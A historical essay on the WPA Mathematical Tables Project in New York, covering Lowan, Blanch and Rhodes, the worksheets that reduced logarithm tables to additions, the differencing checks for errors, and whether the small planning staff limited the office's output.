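# Planning as a limit on output in the WPA Mathematical Tables Project

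## The project, its workers and its purpose

The Mathematical Tables Project was a computing office in New York City that produced tables of mathematical functions, mostly by hand, from 1938 to 1948. It began as a work-relief scheme during the Depression. At its height it had a staff of about 450, which made it the largest computing organisation in the world, according to *Prehistory*, a short history by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the federal laboratory that inherited the Project. Nearly all of the staff were "computers", which then meant people whose job was to calculate. About a dozen mathematicians decided what they should calculate and how.

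### What the tables were for

A table of a mathematical function lists the function's value at many closely spaced inputs. Someone who needed the exponential of 0.7342 in 1938 could work it out by hand, which was slow, or look it up. If the input fell between two lines of the table, the reader interpolated, estimating the value from its neighbours. Finer spacing made interpolation easier but the book longer. The Project's table of the exponential function, published in 1939, ran from −2.5 to 2.5 in steps of 0.0001, giving about 50,000 entries, each to 15 or 18 decimal places. The National Bureau of Standards (1945) listed several shorter tables in the same volume.

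Printed tables let a navigator check a position in a few seconds. Working one out from a sextant sighting could take up to 15 minutes, according to Time's *Azimuth Project*, a contemporary report on a sister scheme in Philadelphia, and an aeroplane at 200 miles an hour covers 50 miles in that time. The New York office served a wider range of users. Engineers could look up the stiffness of standard structural sections, and physicists could look up a function they needed for the scattering of charged particles by atomic nuclei. NSA's *The Mathematical Tables Project*, a short history from the American signals-intelligence agency, explains that codebreakers relied on handbooks of tables for their statistical tests.

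A wrong digit in such a book could mislead readers for a long time, because they had no easy way to find it without repeating the calculation the table was meant to save them. Roegel (2017) gives an example in *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project’s table of natural logarithms (1941)*. Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery lieutenant, spent six years on a table of natural logarithms to 48 decimal places, published in 1778. When the Project compared the first 20 places with its own figures, it found errors in the logarithms of 13 numbers, including 829. Most or all of the errors were misprints. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, anyone who built a larger table from Wolfram's could have carried the error at 829 into the entries for 2487, 3316 and many other multiples.

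### A relief agency and a scientific sponsor

The Works Progress Administration (WPA), later renamed the Work Projects Administration, was an agency of President Roosevelt's New Deal that paid unemployed people to work on public projects. Much of the work was construction. Joy Lisi Rankin's *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project* quotes a 1937 tally of 29,000 miles of new road and 1,099 school buildings in 13 months. In New York, the agency also wanted a large project that people could do indoors. David Alan Grier, the Project's main historian, writes in *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, written for the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), that the WPA's leaders learned that the government had run a computing laboratory for ballistics research during the First World War, and thought that a more general one might be useful to science and engineering.

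The WPA existed to give people jobs, and this shaped the Project at least as much as any scientific aim. Because the agency had to employ as many people as possible, the computers did most of the work with pencil and paper, although desk calculators were fairly common by then, according to the NSA history. Roegel says the purpose was less to finish the tables quickly than to keep the computers busy while getting some useful work done. Any explanation of what held the Project back has to take this into account, because an office that justifies its budget by how many people it employs has little reason to hurry.

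It is not quite clear how widely the pencil-and-paper rule applied. According to NIST, the project had a small number of second-hand adding machines, most of which needed refurbishing, and the project leads used them to compute starting values and verify results. The Christian Science Monitor, in its review of Grier's book on the history of human computers, reports that more than 300 human computers were at work in 1940, half of them with paper and pencil, which seems to imply that the other half used some kind of machine. The two descriptions may refer to different years.

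The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, provided the scientific side of the Project. According to its library record, the title page of the Work Projects Administration's *Table of natural logarithms* (1941) names the Bureau's director, Lyman Briggs, as official sponsor. By NIST's account, the WPA paid the computers, while the Bureau provided funds for premises, equipment and the small group of mathematicians who ran the Project. If so, the two groups were funded from different budgets, and the WPA could add another hundred computers without anyone hiring another mathematician.

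The Philadelphia scheme was organized in much the same way. *Time* reported that it had about 250 relief workers under eight supervisors who were not on relief, six of them mathematicians.

Scientists mostly looked down on the New York project. In the version that MAA prints, a member of the National Academy of Sciences reasoned that mathematicians are successful and the poor are not, so the poor cannot be scientists. He wanted the government to spend the money on fellowships instead, and guessed that the sum that fed the families of 450 workers might support up to 30 students of mathematics. His estimate may have been careless, since it makes one fellowship cost as much as fifteen relief wages. Because of the stigma, no mathematician with a reputation to lose would agree to lead the Project.

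### Lowan, Blanch and Rhodes

Arnold Lowan did agree. He came from Iasi in Romania, took a degree in chemical engineering in Bucharest, and emigrated to the United States in 1924. He had a doctorate from Columbia University and had spent time at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but in 1937 he was teaching evening classes at Brooklyn College. As the Project's director, he handled its administration and outside relations, while one of his evening students took charge of the mathematics.

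Gertrude Blanch came to New York from Poland in 1907, aged ten. Her father died in 1914, the year she finished high school, and she supported her mother by working in clerical jobs for the next 14 years, rising to office manager for a hat dealer. When she wanted to leave and study full-time, he offered to pay her tuition if she stayed, so she took her first degree at New York University in the evenings. She received a doctorate from Cornell in 1935 for a thesis in algebraic geometry, which had little to do with computing tables. After a year of temporary teaching, she returned to bookkeeping, at a firm that made cameras for colour photography, and enrolled in Lowan's course on relativity to keep up her mathematics. In an interview quoted in MacTutor's *Gertrude Blanch*, she recalled that she and Lowan used to take the same bus home. One night he praised her papers and she mentioned her doctorate,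 and the next night he offered her a job. She joined the Project as its chief mathematician in February 1938.

Rankin thinks that Blanch's years working in offices mattered as much as her degree, and that she probably learned about the division of labour there. This is an inference, but a persuasive one, because few people with a doctorate in mathematics had also managed an office, and the job needed someone who could do both kinds of work.

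Ida Rhodes joined the project in 1940. She was born Hadassah Itzkowitz in Ukraine and emigrated with her family in 1913. At Cornell she attended mathematics classes in the morning and then worked twelve-hour shifts as a nurse. She left in 1923 with a bachelor's and a master's degree, but almost none of her work over the next 17 years required them. MacTutor's *Ida Rhodes*, which corrects earlier biographies against official records, lists nursing, a period of school-teaching in Houston, merchandise control at Macy's, the accounts of her father's sportswear shop, and a clerk's post at the New York State Labor Department. In 1957 an IBM memorandum called her "perhaps the outstanding programmer of all time", according to the Library of Congress' *Of Note* (2022).

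The Project used Rhodes's nursing skills before her mathematics. Many of the computers were ill or disabled, and Rhodes, one of the Project's few mathematicians, told an interviewer that looking after them took up a great part of her day. She and Blanch started on the mathematics in the evening, when everybody else had gone home and the telephone had stopped ringing.

### The computers

Earlier computing offices had mostly hired well-educated assistants who could work independently. According to David Alan Grier's *The Math Tables Project of the work projects administration* (1998), the project stood apart from them because it used unskilled labour to mass-produce calculations. The workers, called computers, were New Yorkers on relief, and the mathematicians sorted them by the arithmetic they could do. Grier told an interviewer for Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005) that some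 did not grasp negative numbers and most did not understand division.

Their schooling is harder to establish. In the same interview Grier called them 450 homeless people, but he was probably speaking loosely, since elsewhere he writes of the jobless and of workers with families to feed. MacTutor describes them as previously unemployed clerks. The MAA's review of Grier's book *When Computers Were Human* says that most workers in the large computing offices in general were high school graduates who needed a job. It would be odd for a clerk or a high school graduate to be unable to divide, even after some years out of work. But Rankin notes that more than 30 million American adults in the 1930s had not completed eighth grade, and many such people would have come to a relief office in New York. Most likely the staff was mixed, and the mathematicians had to plan for its weakest members. The accounts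 agree that few of the computers had any mathematical training, so nobody could give them a formula and expect them to work from it unaided.

Their health was often poor. Rankin mentions polio, tuberculosis, epilepsy and physical disabilities. Rhodes thought that people who praised the tables had missed the larger achievement of turning "abject and self-despising people" into a team with pride in its work. She may have been sentimental thirty years later, but the WPA would have recognised this as a result, even though counting published volumes would not measure it.

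IEEE Computer Society's *Ida Rhodes (Hadassah Itzkowitz)* describes the Project as an effort to relieve unemployment among mathematicians. It gave jobs to about a dozen of them.

### From 1938 to 1948

The Project started in January 1938, and its first volumes appeared in 1939. NIST puts the staff at 450 by 1940, while the archival guide to Blanch's papers, in SNAC's *Blanch, G. (Gertrude), 1897-*, gives 1941. The four volumes of natural logarithms came out in 1941. By the winter of 1942 the office was working largely for the military.

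WPA funding ended in March 1943, according to a 1945 circular from the National Bureau of Standards and the Bureau's *Mathematical Tables* (1947). Several biographies put the change in 1942, but there is little reason to prefer later sources to documents written within a few years of the event by the organisation that took over the Project. The Bureau then ran the office itself, with a smaller staff and better machines, and a wartime panel of mathematicians set its programme. In July 1947 the office became the Bureau's Computation Laboratory. In 1948 a number of its members moved to Washington; Blanch left for a new institute in Los Angeles and Lowan for a post at Yeshiva University. Grier counts 28 volumes published over the ten years; NIST counts 37, presumably using a wider definition.

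### Planners, computers and the pace of work

Most modern accounts of life inside the office draw on Grier's research, which the NIST, NSA and SNAC pages all cite, or on interviews in the Smithsonian Institution's *Computer Oral History Collection*, recorded between 1969 and 1977. Rhodes and Blanch were both interviewed in spring 1973, more than thirty years after the events. When four modern accounts agree on a detail, they may all be repeating the same source. The accounts also contain small errors. Grier's article for MAA dates Blanch's doctorate to 1934 and says she was keeping books for a hat store when the Project recruited her, while MacTutor gives 1935 and the camera firm. The Bureau's circulars are more reliable, but they are catalogues that give dates and titles and almost nothing about how people spent their days.

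The accounts all describe the same division of the staff into planners and computers. The planners were mathematicians who chose the methods, designed the worksheets and judged the results. Blanch led them, and the office called them the Planning Committee. The computers were the workers who filled in the worksheets. Each worksheet was a ruled sheet that broke a calculation into single arithmetic steps, with a place for the result of each.

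A planner had to prepare the sheets for a function before the computers could begin on it, and had to be satisfied with the table before it could go to the printer. There were several hundred computers and very few planners, so the number of planners may have limited the whole office's output. If so, two or three more mathematicians would have led to more tables, but another fifty computers would only have added to the people waiting for work. The same may now be true of research groups in which a few experts direct many AI research agents, systems that use tools to carry out research tasks over many steps.

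The claim that planning limited output could easily be wrong for the New York office. One set of worksheets might have kept a roomful of people adding for months, in which case the arithmetic was the slow part and the planners had time to spare. Or the pace may have had no single cause, because the agency that paid the human computers wanted them employed and did not much mind when the tables were finished. Which explanation is closer to the truth depends first on how much work a planner could get out of one worksheet.

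## How worksheets let people who could only add compute logarithms

A computer started at the top of a worksheet and filled in the blanks in order. Grier, in a chapter of Akera and Aspray's *Using History To Teach Computer Science and Related Disciplines* (2004), calls the worksheet the first tool scientists developed for managing computers. He traces it to Nevil Maskelyne, who ran the British *Nautical Almanac* in the 1770s. Maskelyne drew a grid on one side of the paper, wrote instructions down the margin, and posted the sheets to computers who worked at home. Sometimes he added a small diagram of the calculation on the back, presumably because he expected the computers to want to follow it.

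Gaspard de Prony, a French civil engineer, came closer to what the New York office did. During the Revolution, France considered dividing the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90 degrees, which would have required new trigonometric tables for surveyors. De Prony knew Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker does one small part of the job. His small planning staff reduced the tables to long series of additions and drew up worksheets, which about ninety other workers filled in. They finished eighteen manuscript volumes in about three years. According to Grier in Akera and Aspray, nobody built another office like it until 1938, because few problems were big enough to need one. Eight to twelve people with a table of logarithms or, later, some adding machines could handle most calculations.

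### What the computer no longer had to decide

A mathematician who wants the logarithm of 10,037 has to choose among several methods, then decide at each stage what to do next, how many decimal places to carry, and when the remaining terms are too small to matter. Because she understands what the numbers mean, she also knows that the answer must be slightly larger than the logarithm of 10,036, and if it comes out smaller, she will go back and look for the mistake.

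The planner picked the method and fixed the order of the steps, so a human computer with a worksheet only had to carry out the next line, such as "add line 4 to line 5". Nothing on the sheet needed to mention logarithms. During the war, when some of the office's work was secret, worksheets could also hide the purpose of a calculation from the staff. In his article for MAA, Grier says that Blanch became adept at preparing calculations that gave the staff no clue to the problem behind them. She left out the physical description, the units and the assumptions. According to NIST, some of the staff did calculations for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, without knowing what they were for.

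Grier told Washington Technology about a visit the mathematician John von Neumann made to another office, the Admiralty Computing Service in wartime England. On the train back to London, von Neumann and the office's head, John Todd, sketched out one of its problems on paper and saw that it was a strict set of instructions requiring no judgement. Grier believes this was when von Neumann realised that computation was programmable. Filling in a worksheet took no judgement, but writing one took a good deal, and the computing offices called that work planning. The staff of ENIAC, an early electronic computer, introduced the word "program" in its modern sense.

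The worksheets did not show what the numbers meant, so someone adding line 4 to line 5 could not tell if the answer was absurd. The planners needed another way to catch mistakes that common sense would have caught.

### The groups and the coloured pencils

Most of the computers only added. A smaller group subtracted, a still smaller one multiplied by a single digit, and NIST says just one or two people did division. According to Rankin, Blanch watched people do addition and then moved the more able ones on to subtraction and multiplication.

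A planner can break any multiplication into single-digit multiplications and additions. Suppose a sheet calls for 4,817 times 36. One person multiplies 4,817 by 6 and gets 28,902. Another multiplies it by 3 and gets 14,451. An adder then shifts 14,451 one place to the left and adds it to 28,902, which gives 173,412. Division is harder to break up, because in long division the worker has to guess each digit of the answer and try again if the guess is wrong. A planner with hundreds of adders and one or two dividers therefore had a strong reason to look for methods that avoided division.

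Negative numbers were the other obstacle, so Blanch had people write positive numbers in black pencil and negative numbers in red, and she put up a large sign with the rules. If both numbers were the same color, the adder added them and wrote the answer in that color. If the colors differed, the adder handed the sheets to Group 2, the subtraction team.

The rules work because adding two negative numbers is ordinary addition with a minus sign in front of the answer. To add minus 3 and minus 5, an adder could add 3 and 5 and write the 8 in red. Adding a black 7 and a red 5 requires comparing the numbers, subtracting the smaller from the larger, and giving the answer the colour of the larger. The adders could not subtract, but they could tell when the colours differed. The rules therefore let people who did not understand negative numbers add them correctly and pass each sheet to someone who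 could do the next step. Without the rules, a supervisor would have had to answer the same question many times a day.

Workers would still have had to pass sheets back and forth across the room if a calculation changed colour on every other line. A method in which nearly every step was an addition of black numbers was much better, and the planners found one for the table of natural logarithms.

### The natural logarithms of 1941

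The natural logarithm of a number x, written ln x, is the power to which you raise the constant e (about 2.71828) to get x. The first two of the Project's four volumes list it to 16 decimal places for every whole number up to 99,999. Roegel reconstructed the table and explains how the Project computed it.

The planners started from Wolfram's table of 1778, which gave the logarithms of the first 2,200 whole numbers, of the primes up to 10,009, and of some other numbers in that range. Illness had kept Wolfram from computing six of the values, so the Project worked from a 1794 reprint that included them.

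For a composite number, one that is the product of smaller whole numbers, the planners used the rule

ln AB = ln A + ln B

For example, 10,036 is 52 times 193, and Wolfram's table gives the logarithms of both factors. A computer copied out the two logarithms and added them. A single addition is enough for each of the 81,629 composite numbers between 10,009 and 99,999, but somebody had to find the factors first. The British Association for the Advancement of Science had published the factors of every number below 100,000 in 1935, so the Project could have looked them up, but Roegel does not say whether it used that book.

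A prime's logarithm cannot be found by adding the logarithms of smaller factors, because a prime has none. Wolfram had found an ingenious way around this, which Roegel illustrates with the prime 3,343. Seven times 3,343 is 23,401, one more than 23,400, which is a product of small primes whose logarithms are easy to get. A short series gives the difference between ln 23,401 and ln 23,400. Adding that difference to ln 23,400 and subtracting ln 7 gives ln 3,343. A planner who used this method would have had to find a convenient product for each of the 8,361 primes between 10,009 and 100,000.

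The Project used a formula that works the same way for every prime. If n is a large prime, then n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, so they are composite and the addition rule covers them. Their product is n² − 1, which is only just smaller than n². The average of their two logarithms is therefore only just smaller than ln n, and the shortfall is half of ln[n²/(n² − 1)]. There is a standard series for half the logarithm of a fraction of the form (1 + x)/(1 − x):

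½ ln[(1 + x)/(1 − x)] = x + x³/3 + x⁵/5 + …

If x is 1/(2n² − 1), the fraction on the left becomes exactly n²/(n² − 1). This gives

ln n = [ln(n − 1) + ln(n + 1)]/2 + 1/(2n² − 1) + 1/[3(2n² − 1)³] + …

For primes above 10,009 the Project kept only the first term of the series, 1/(2n² − 1), and dropped the rest.

The first prime after 10,009 is 10,037. Its neighbours are 10,036 (2 × 2 × 13 × 193) and 10,038 (2 × 3 × 7 × 239). A planner could have had someone add four logarithms for each neighbour, but Wolfram's table also lists the logarithms of 52 (2 × 2 × 13) and 42 (2 × 3 × 7), so one addition each is enough. The layout below is a reconstruction from the formulas, and the Project's own sheets may have looked different. The third column is for the reader, and the computer did not need it.

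| Line | Instruction | What the number is | Entry | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy from list | ln 52 | 3.95124 37185 81427 35489 | copying |
| 2 | Copy from list | ln 193 | 5.26269 01889 04885 55185 | copying |
| 3 | Line 1 + line 2 | ln 10,036 | 9.21393 39074 86312 90674 | **addition** |
| 4 | Copy from list | ln 42 | 3.73766 96182 83368 30592 | copying |
| 5 | Copy from list | ln 239 | 5.47646 35519 31510 66696 | copying |
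| 6 | Line 4 + line 5 | ln 10,038 | 9.21413 31702 14878 97288 | **addition** |
| 7 | Line 3 + line 6 | sum of the two | 18.42806 70777 01191 87962 | **addition** |
| 8 | Half of line 7 | their average | 9.21403 35388 50595 93981 | halving |
| 9 | Copy from list | 1/(2n² − 1) | 0.00000 00049 63204 36624 | copying |
| 10 | Line 8 + line 9 | ln 10,037 | 9.21403 35438 13800 30605 | **addition** |

The office worked to 20 places this way and then rounded to 16. In Roegel's reproduction of the first volume's layout, the decimals are in blocks of five, five and six, so the logarithm of 10,037 is written 9.21403 35438 138003.

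Four of the ten lines are additions and five are copying. Line 8 is a halving, but multiplying by 5 and moving the decimal point gives the same answer, so the people who did one-digit multiplication could have handled it. Line 9 is harder because somebody first had to divide 1 by 201,482,737. That would have meant 8,361 long divisions for an office with one or two dividers. Roegel does not say how the Project got these values. The project leads may have calculated them on the adding machines they used for starting values. Or adders may have built up most of the list from a few starting values, much as de Prony's workers had built up their tables, because 1/(2n² − 1) changes very smoothly from one number to the next.

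The planners could safely drop the rest of the series. For 10,037, the first omitted term is about 4 in the 26th decimal place, and the office kept only 20 places. The omitted terms get smaller as n grows, so a planner needed to check only the smallest prime on the list.

The formula also never requires the logarithm of a prime larger than about half the number whose logarithm is being computed, because the even numbers on either side of a prime are each twice a smaller number. Starting from a complete list up to 10,009, the office could therefore compute the whole table in four rounds, reaching 20,018, then 40,036, then 80,072, and then the end. Within a round, once the composite numbers were done, the primes did not depend on one another, so hundreds of people could have worked on them at once.

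The last two volumes needed even less planning. They list the logarithms of decimal numbers up to 10, in steps of 0.0001. Since 1.0037 is 10,037 divided by 10,000, its logarithm is ln 10,037 minus ln 10,000, or

9.21403 35438 13800 30605 − 9.21034 03719 76182 73607 = 0.00369 31718 37617 56998

The number subtracted is the same for every entry. Workers following one instruction therefore produced about 100,000 more logarithms, each by a single subtraction from a 20-place value already on a worksheet. Numbers below 1 have negative logarithms, so the first 9,999 answers would have been in red. The printers put the minus sign only on every fifth line.

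The planners needed only one scheme for the composite numbers, one for the primes and one for the decimals. The scheme for primes would have taken them as long to devise for 80 primes as it did for 8,361. But logarithms are an unusually favourable case, because few functions turn multiplication into addition and because the planners could start from Wolfram's six years of work. The Project also tabulated Bessel functions, which physicists use for waves and vibrations, and these have no rule as simple as ln AB = ln A + ln B.

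### Finding the errors

Each of these numbers has 20 decimal places, and people copied them by hand all day, so they almost certainly made mistakes. According to NSA, the sheets went from the computers to a separate group that checked for errors. Rankin adds that the worksheets let computers check one another's work before the floor supervisors, and finally Blanch, looked at it.

The traditional way to check a computation was to do it twice. In the 1760s the *Nautical Almanac* had four people computing and a fifth, the comparator, who looked for differences between duplicate answers. But when Charles Babbage hired two computers in the 1820s to work independently on a set of astronomical tables, there were still more errors than he could tolerate, so he set out to build a machine to do the work, as Grier recounts in Akera and Aspray.

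In the MAA article, Grier says Blanch quickly learned that computing every number three times was not enough to catch every error, because people who do the same calculation by the same technique are likely to make the same mistakes. If anything, worksheets would make this worse, since everyone copies the same starting values and takes the same steps in the same order. If a planner had written down a wrong constant, all three computers would have gotten the same wrong answer, however carefully they worked.

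She relied instead on the differencing test. A computer subtracts each entry from the next, then does the same with the list of differences, and so on. The differences soon become constant or nearly constant unless an entry is wrong.

The squares of whole numbers are a simple example. In the table below, the square of 15 should be 225, but somebody swapped two digits and wrote 252.

| Number | Entry | Next entry minus this one | Change in that difference |
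|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 121 | 23 | |
| 12 | 144 | 25 | 2 |
| 13 | 169 | 27 | 2 |
| 14 | 196 | 56 | 29 |
| 15 | **252** | 4 | −52 |
| 16 | 256 | 33 | 29 |
| 17 | 289 | 35 | 2 |
| 18 | 324 | 37 | 2 |
| 19 | 361 | | |

For squares, every number in the last column should be 2. Here three numbers differ from 2, and the one that differs most is beside the wrong entry. The 29s above and below it are each 27 too large, which is also the size of the mistake, since the entry is 252 instead of 225. Whoever did the subtractions did not need to know what a square is, or that the correct answer is 225.

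Logarithms take more rounds of subtraction before the pattern settles. Around 10,000, with 20 decimal places, they take six. A single wrong entry then disturbs seven lines, and the middle one is out by 20 times the original mistake, so most mistakes are very easy to see. But subtraction also magnifies rounding errors. Every correct entry is off by up to half a unit in its last place, and after six rounds these errors typically add up to about nine units. A mistake of one unit in the 20th place can therefore go unnoticed among the rounding errors, and Roegel expects that a few such mistakes survived. They hardly matter in a table with 16 places, because each would change the rounded figure only about once in 10,000 times. The office then ran the differencing test again on the rounded values.

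For this table, the test could also catch some of the planners' mistakes. Primes and composite numbers are mixed on every page, and the office computed them by different methods. If a planner had written 1/(2n²) for 1/(2n² − 1), every prime near 10,000 would have been wrong by about 2,500 units in the 20th place while the numbers on either side were right, so the differences would have jumped at each prime. A misprint in Wolfram's logarithm of a larger prime would have shown up in the same way, since the bad value at 829, for instance, would have affected only every 829th line.

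The test cannot detect a mistake that all the entries share. If the office had used a wrong value for ln 10,000 in the last two volumes, every logarithm there would have been off by the same amount, and the differences would still have been smooth.

The computers also checked those later volumes by adding up the 20-place values in groups of ten and comparing each sum with the sum of the ten corresponding values from the first two volumes. Each logarithm in the later volumes is smaller than its counterpart by 4 ln 10, so each sum had to be smaller by exactly 40 ln 10, or about 92.1034. One comparison tested ten entries, but it would not have shown which entry was wrong, and it would have missed two mistakes that cancelled out. It would also have missed a wrong value of ln 10 if the checker had used the same wrong value.

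The best check used a table of common logarithms, which have base 10 instead of e, that Alexander Thompson was publishing in Britain. It covered the numbers from 10,000 to 100,000, also to 20 places. Multiplying a common logarithm by ln 10 gives the natural logarithm. The Project added Thompson's values in groups of ten, multiplied each total by ln 10, and compared the result with the total of its own ten logarithms. Adding first meant one long multiplication for every ten entries, or about 8,000 in all. Thompson had not yet published the part from 20,000 to 30,000, so 10,000 of the Project's entries went without this check. Roegel reports that the comparison found no errors in either table among the rest.

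This is much stronger evidence than any agreement between two computers in New York, because Thompson used neither the Project's worksheets nor its formula for primes. It is hard to think of a mistake that both tables would have shared.

The planners could have computed most of the table by multiplying each of Thompson's values by ln 10, as Wolfram had done with some of the common logarithms available to him. But each entry would then have required multiplying one 20-place number by another, which takes about twenty one-digit multiplications and the addition of a long column, while the addition rule needs a single sum. It would also have left the Project with no independent table to check against, because Thompson's was the only one it had.

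Checks of this kind need a lot of arithmetic but very little mathematics. The Christian Science Monitor mentions a system of "zero checks" for finding errors, devised at the Iowa State Statistical Laboratory by Mary Clem, who was not a mathematician and had only a high school education. In New York, adders and subtracters could do nearly all of the differencing test. But when the differences jumped, somebody had to work out whether the error was in the entry itself, in a value it depended on, in Wolfram's table or in the formula.

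## What the planners had to do themselves

Usually only a planner could settle that, because few other people in the office knew where the formula had come from. By then the planners had already chosen the function, its range and the spacing of its entries. They had searched older tables for usable values and for errors, found a formula, and worked out its largest possible error. They had also computed starting values and written the worksheets. Once the table passed its checks, they still had to write an introduction explaining how to use the book.

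The 1941 table of logarithms went through all these stages, but several were unusually easy for that table. Other tables from the same office show better how hard the stages could be.

### Choosing the function and the spacing

The National Bureau of Standards (1945) wrote that the Project's policy was to tabulate functions of fundamental importance in pure and applied mathematics, and to choose the range and spacing after exchanging views with mathematicians, physicists and engineers in America and abroad. A poor choice could waste a great deal of arithmetic. One of the Project's first volumes, published in 1939, listed the first ten powers of every whole number up to 1,000. A year later the British Association published a larger table of powers, and the Bureau's catalogue lists the Project's table as superseded. The planners might have avoided this by asking the British what they were working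 on.

The planners had to choose the spacing of the entries in the table of arc tan x, published in 1942, which they had not had to do for logarithms of whole numbers. Arc tan x is the angle whose tangent is x, and the table gives it to 12 decimal places for x from 0 to 10,000. The Project printed second differences beside the entries, like those in the last column of the table of squares above, to help readers interpolate. According to the Bureau, the planners chose the spacing so that a reader who used these differences could get all 12 decimals.

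That takes some mathematics. If h is the spacing, the error left after using second differences is at most about

(3/128) × h⁴ × (the fourth derivative of the function)

The fourth derivative of arc tan x peaks at about 4.7 near x = 0.33. For large x it shrinks roughly as 24/x⁵, so the entries can be much further apart there. The first two columns below give the printed ranges and spacings, and the other two are calculated from these using the formula.

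| Range of x | Spacing | Entries | Largest error, in units of the 12th decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.001 | 7,000 | 0.11 |
| 7 to 50 | 0.01 | 4,300 | 0.30 |
| 50 to 300 | 0.1 | 2,500 | 0.18 |
| 300 to 2,000 | 1 | 1,700 | 0.23 |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | 10 | 800 | 0.18 |

The spacing widens tenfold four times, and the error stays below a third of a unit. The whole table has about 16,300 entries, but it would have had ten million with the finest spacing throughout. If the planners had started with a spacing of 0.01, the error near x = 0.33 would have been about 1,100 units, and readers would have lost three of their 12 decimals. The differencing test would not have revealed the problem, because every printed entry would still have been correct.

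### Older tables and missing formulas

Next, the staff had to find useful methods that others had already developed. These were scattered over a dozen fields, including astronomy and electrical engineering, and no single journal collected them. Blanch sent assistants to search the libraries of Columbia, New York University and the United Engineering Society, as Grier recounts in his article for MAA. The assistants could search, but a planner had to decide whether a method would work on the computing floor.

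Planners also had to decide how far to trust older tables. Wolfram's logarithms had few misprints and were good enough to start from, but other tables were less reliable. According to MacTutor, Lowan and Blanch published a paper in 1941 on errors in Hayashi's table of Bessel functions for complex arguments. They presumably found the errors while preparing the Project's own table of such functions, which came out in 1943. A note in *Mechanical Aids to Computation* (1943) reports 22 errors in one part of a volume Hayashi published in 1930.

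Sometimes the literature had no suitable method at all. Blanch became an expert on Mathieu functions, which are solutions of the equation

y″ + (a − 2q cos 2x) y = 0

For a given q, only certain values of a give periodic solutions, and someone has to find those values very accurately before the functions can be tabulated. In a 1946 paper, Blanch remarked that she could find no published way to improve an approximate value except "cumbersome iteration", or repeating a long calculation many times. She worked out a method that corrected a and the coefficients of the solution together. A worksheet could only be as good as its method, and very few people could have supplied a method for these functions. Blanch said the Air Force wanted her in the 1950s because she was "probably the only one who had any experience" with Mathieu functions.

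Where several methods existed, the best one depended on the job. Lowan and Herbert Salzer, another of the planners, published coefficients in 1944 for interpolating in tables of complex numbers. By the National Bureau of Standards' count, finding a single value with their method took the equivalent of 16 ordinary multiplications, compared with 40 for the older method. But for filling in a whole table systematically, the older method needed only about half as much arithmetic. A planner who chose a method for a whole table by its speed on a single value could therefore have doubled the floor's work.

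### Starting values

The planners computed the starting values themselves, on the office's few adding machines.

Reserving the machines for this made sense because a mistake in a starting value can do far more damage than a mistake in an entry. Suppose the computers build a table by repeated addition, as de Prony's workers did, from a first entry, a first difference and a constant second difference. If the second difference is wrong by one unit in the last place, the hundredth step is wrong by 100 × 99/2, or 4,950 units. The planner therefore has to supply about four more decimal places than the printed table will have.

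The differencing test would not catch this mistake either, because the wrong entries still lie on a smooth curve. The planner needs a second way to compute some later entry, to check that the additions give the right number. This is probably part of what NIST means by verifying results on the machines.

### Worksheets, failed checks and floor supervisors

After that the planners could write the worksheets. They also had to organize the work so that hundreds of people always had something to do and finished sheets came back on a regular schedule. Some of the staff made this harder. Grier (2001) says in *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age* that some of the computers thwarted the calculations, and that a handful cared more about forming a union.

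Blanch built checks into the methods themselves, which Grier compares to a bookkeeper's practice. A bookkeeper adds a page of figures both across and down, and knows that something is wrong if the two grand totals differ. Blanch had kept books for a living, so this would have come naturally to her. Beth (2011), in *Wednesday Geek Woman*, summarises an interview in which Blanch described using similar checks after the calculation was finished, to find typing errors in the manuscripts. A proofreader could do this without knowing what the table was about.

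Floor supervisors could take over some of the checking, though Rankin does not say exactly what they decided. They could certainly see whether a sheet was complete and the colours were right. When the differences jumped at a single entry, they could send that entry back to be recomputed.

A planner could also turn some of her own judgement into a rule for supervisors. In the logarithm table, the correct sixth differences (the results of six rounds of subtraction) are almost zero near 10,000, and rounding errors can add at most 32 units in the 20th place to them. The planner had to work out this limit only once, and a supervisor could then treat any larger sixth difference in that part of the table as a mistake without asking anyone.

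Other failures would have needed a mathematician to diagnose them. If a second computer got the same suspicious value from the same sheet, the fault was probably in the sheet or in a number copied from a list. Jumps at every prime would have suggested a fault in the formula for primes, but a supervisor who did not know which formula applied to which entry would have had no reason to check it. The educated assistants in earlier computing offices could have investigated a bad result before taking it to the head of the office.

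### The introduction

The planners also had to explain to readers how to interpolate. Lowan described the methods for the logarithm volumes, and Roegel illustrates one of them with ln 1.23456:

ln 1.23456 = ln(12345.6/12345) + ln 12,345 − ln 10,000

The last two logarithms are in the table. The fraction is 1 + x, with x about 0.0000486. Its logarithm is x − x²/2 + x³/3 − …, and three terms are enough for 16 decimal places. The general interpolation formula would have been more trouble here, because the logarithm volumes did not print second differences and the reader would have had to compute them first.

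Lowan also had to provide for readers who knew the logarithm and wanted the number. According to Roegel, simple proportion between two neighbouring entries gives about ten significant figures. The introduction suggested better methods for anyone who needed more figures.

Harder functions seem to have needed longer explanations. The first volume of logarithms has 18 pages of front matter and 501 pages of tables, while the second volume of sine, cosine and exponential integrals has 37 pages of front matter and only 225 pages of tables. This is a crude measure, since front matter includes title pages and lists as well as mathematics, but planners evidently could not estimate how much writing a volume needed from the size of its tables.

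### Evenings

Rhodes gave the most direct testimony about the planners' time. She recalled that nursing took up much of her day and that she and Blanch did the mathematics in the evening. According to MacTutor, the evening work included her consistency checking, so not all of it was planning.

Her account is good evidence that people on the computing floor interrupted the planners, since she had no obvious reason to invent it. It is much weaker evidence of how much time they lost, because she was speaking more than thirty years later and gave no hours. She joined in 1940, after the first volumes had come out, so she could not describe how Blanch had spent the previous two years. She also did not say that computers ever sat idle because the worksheets were not ready. The two planners may have worked late because the whole office was waiting for them, or because evenings were the only quiet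 time.

According to MacTutor, Blanch also taught evening courses at Brooklyn College from 1940 to 1942, so either she and Rhodes planned tables together on only some evenings in those years, or Rhodes was thinking mainly of later years. As chief planner, Blanch had hundreds of people waiting for worksheets, but she may have kept teaching because she needed the money or wanted a way back into a college post when the relief money ran out.

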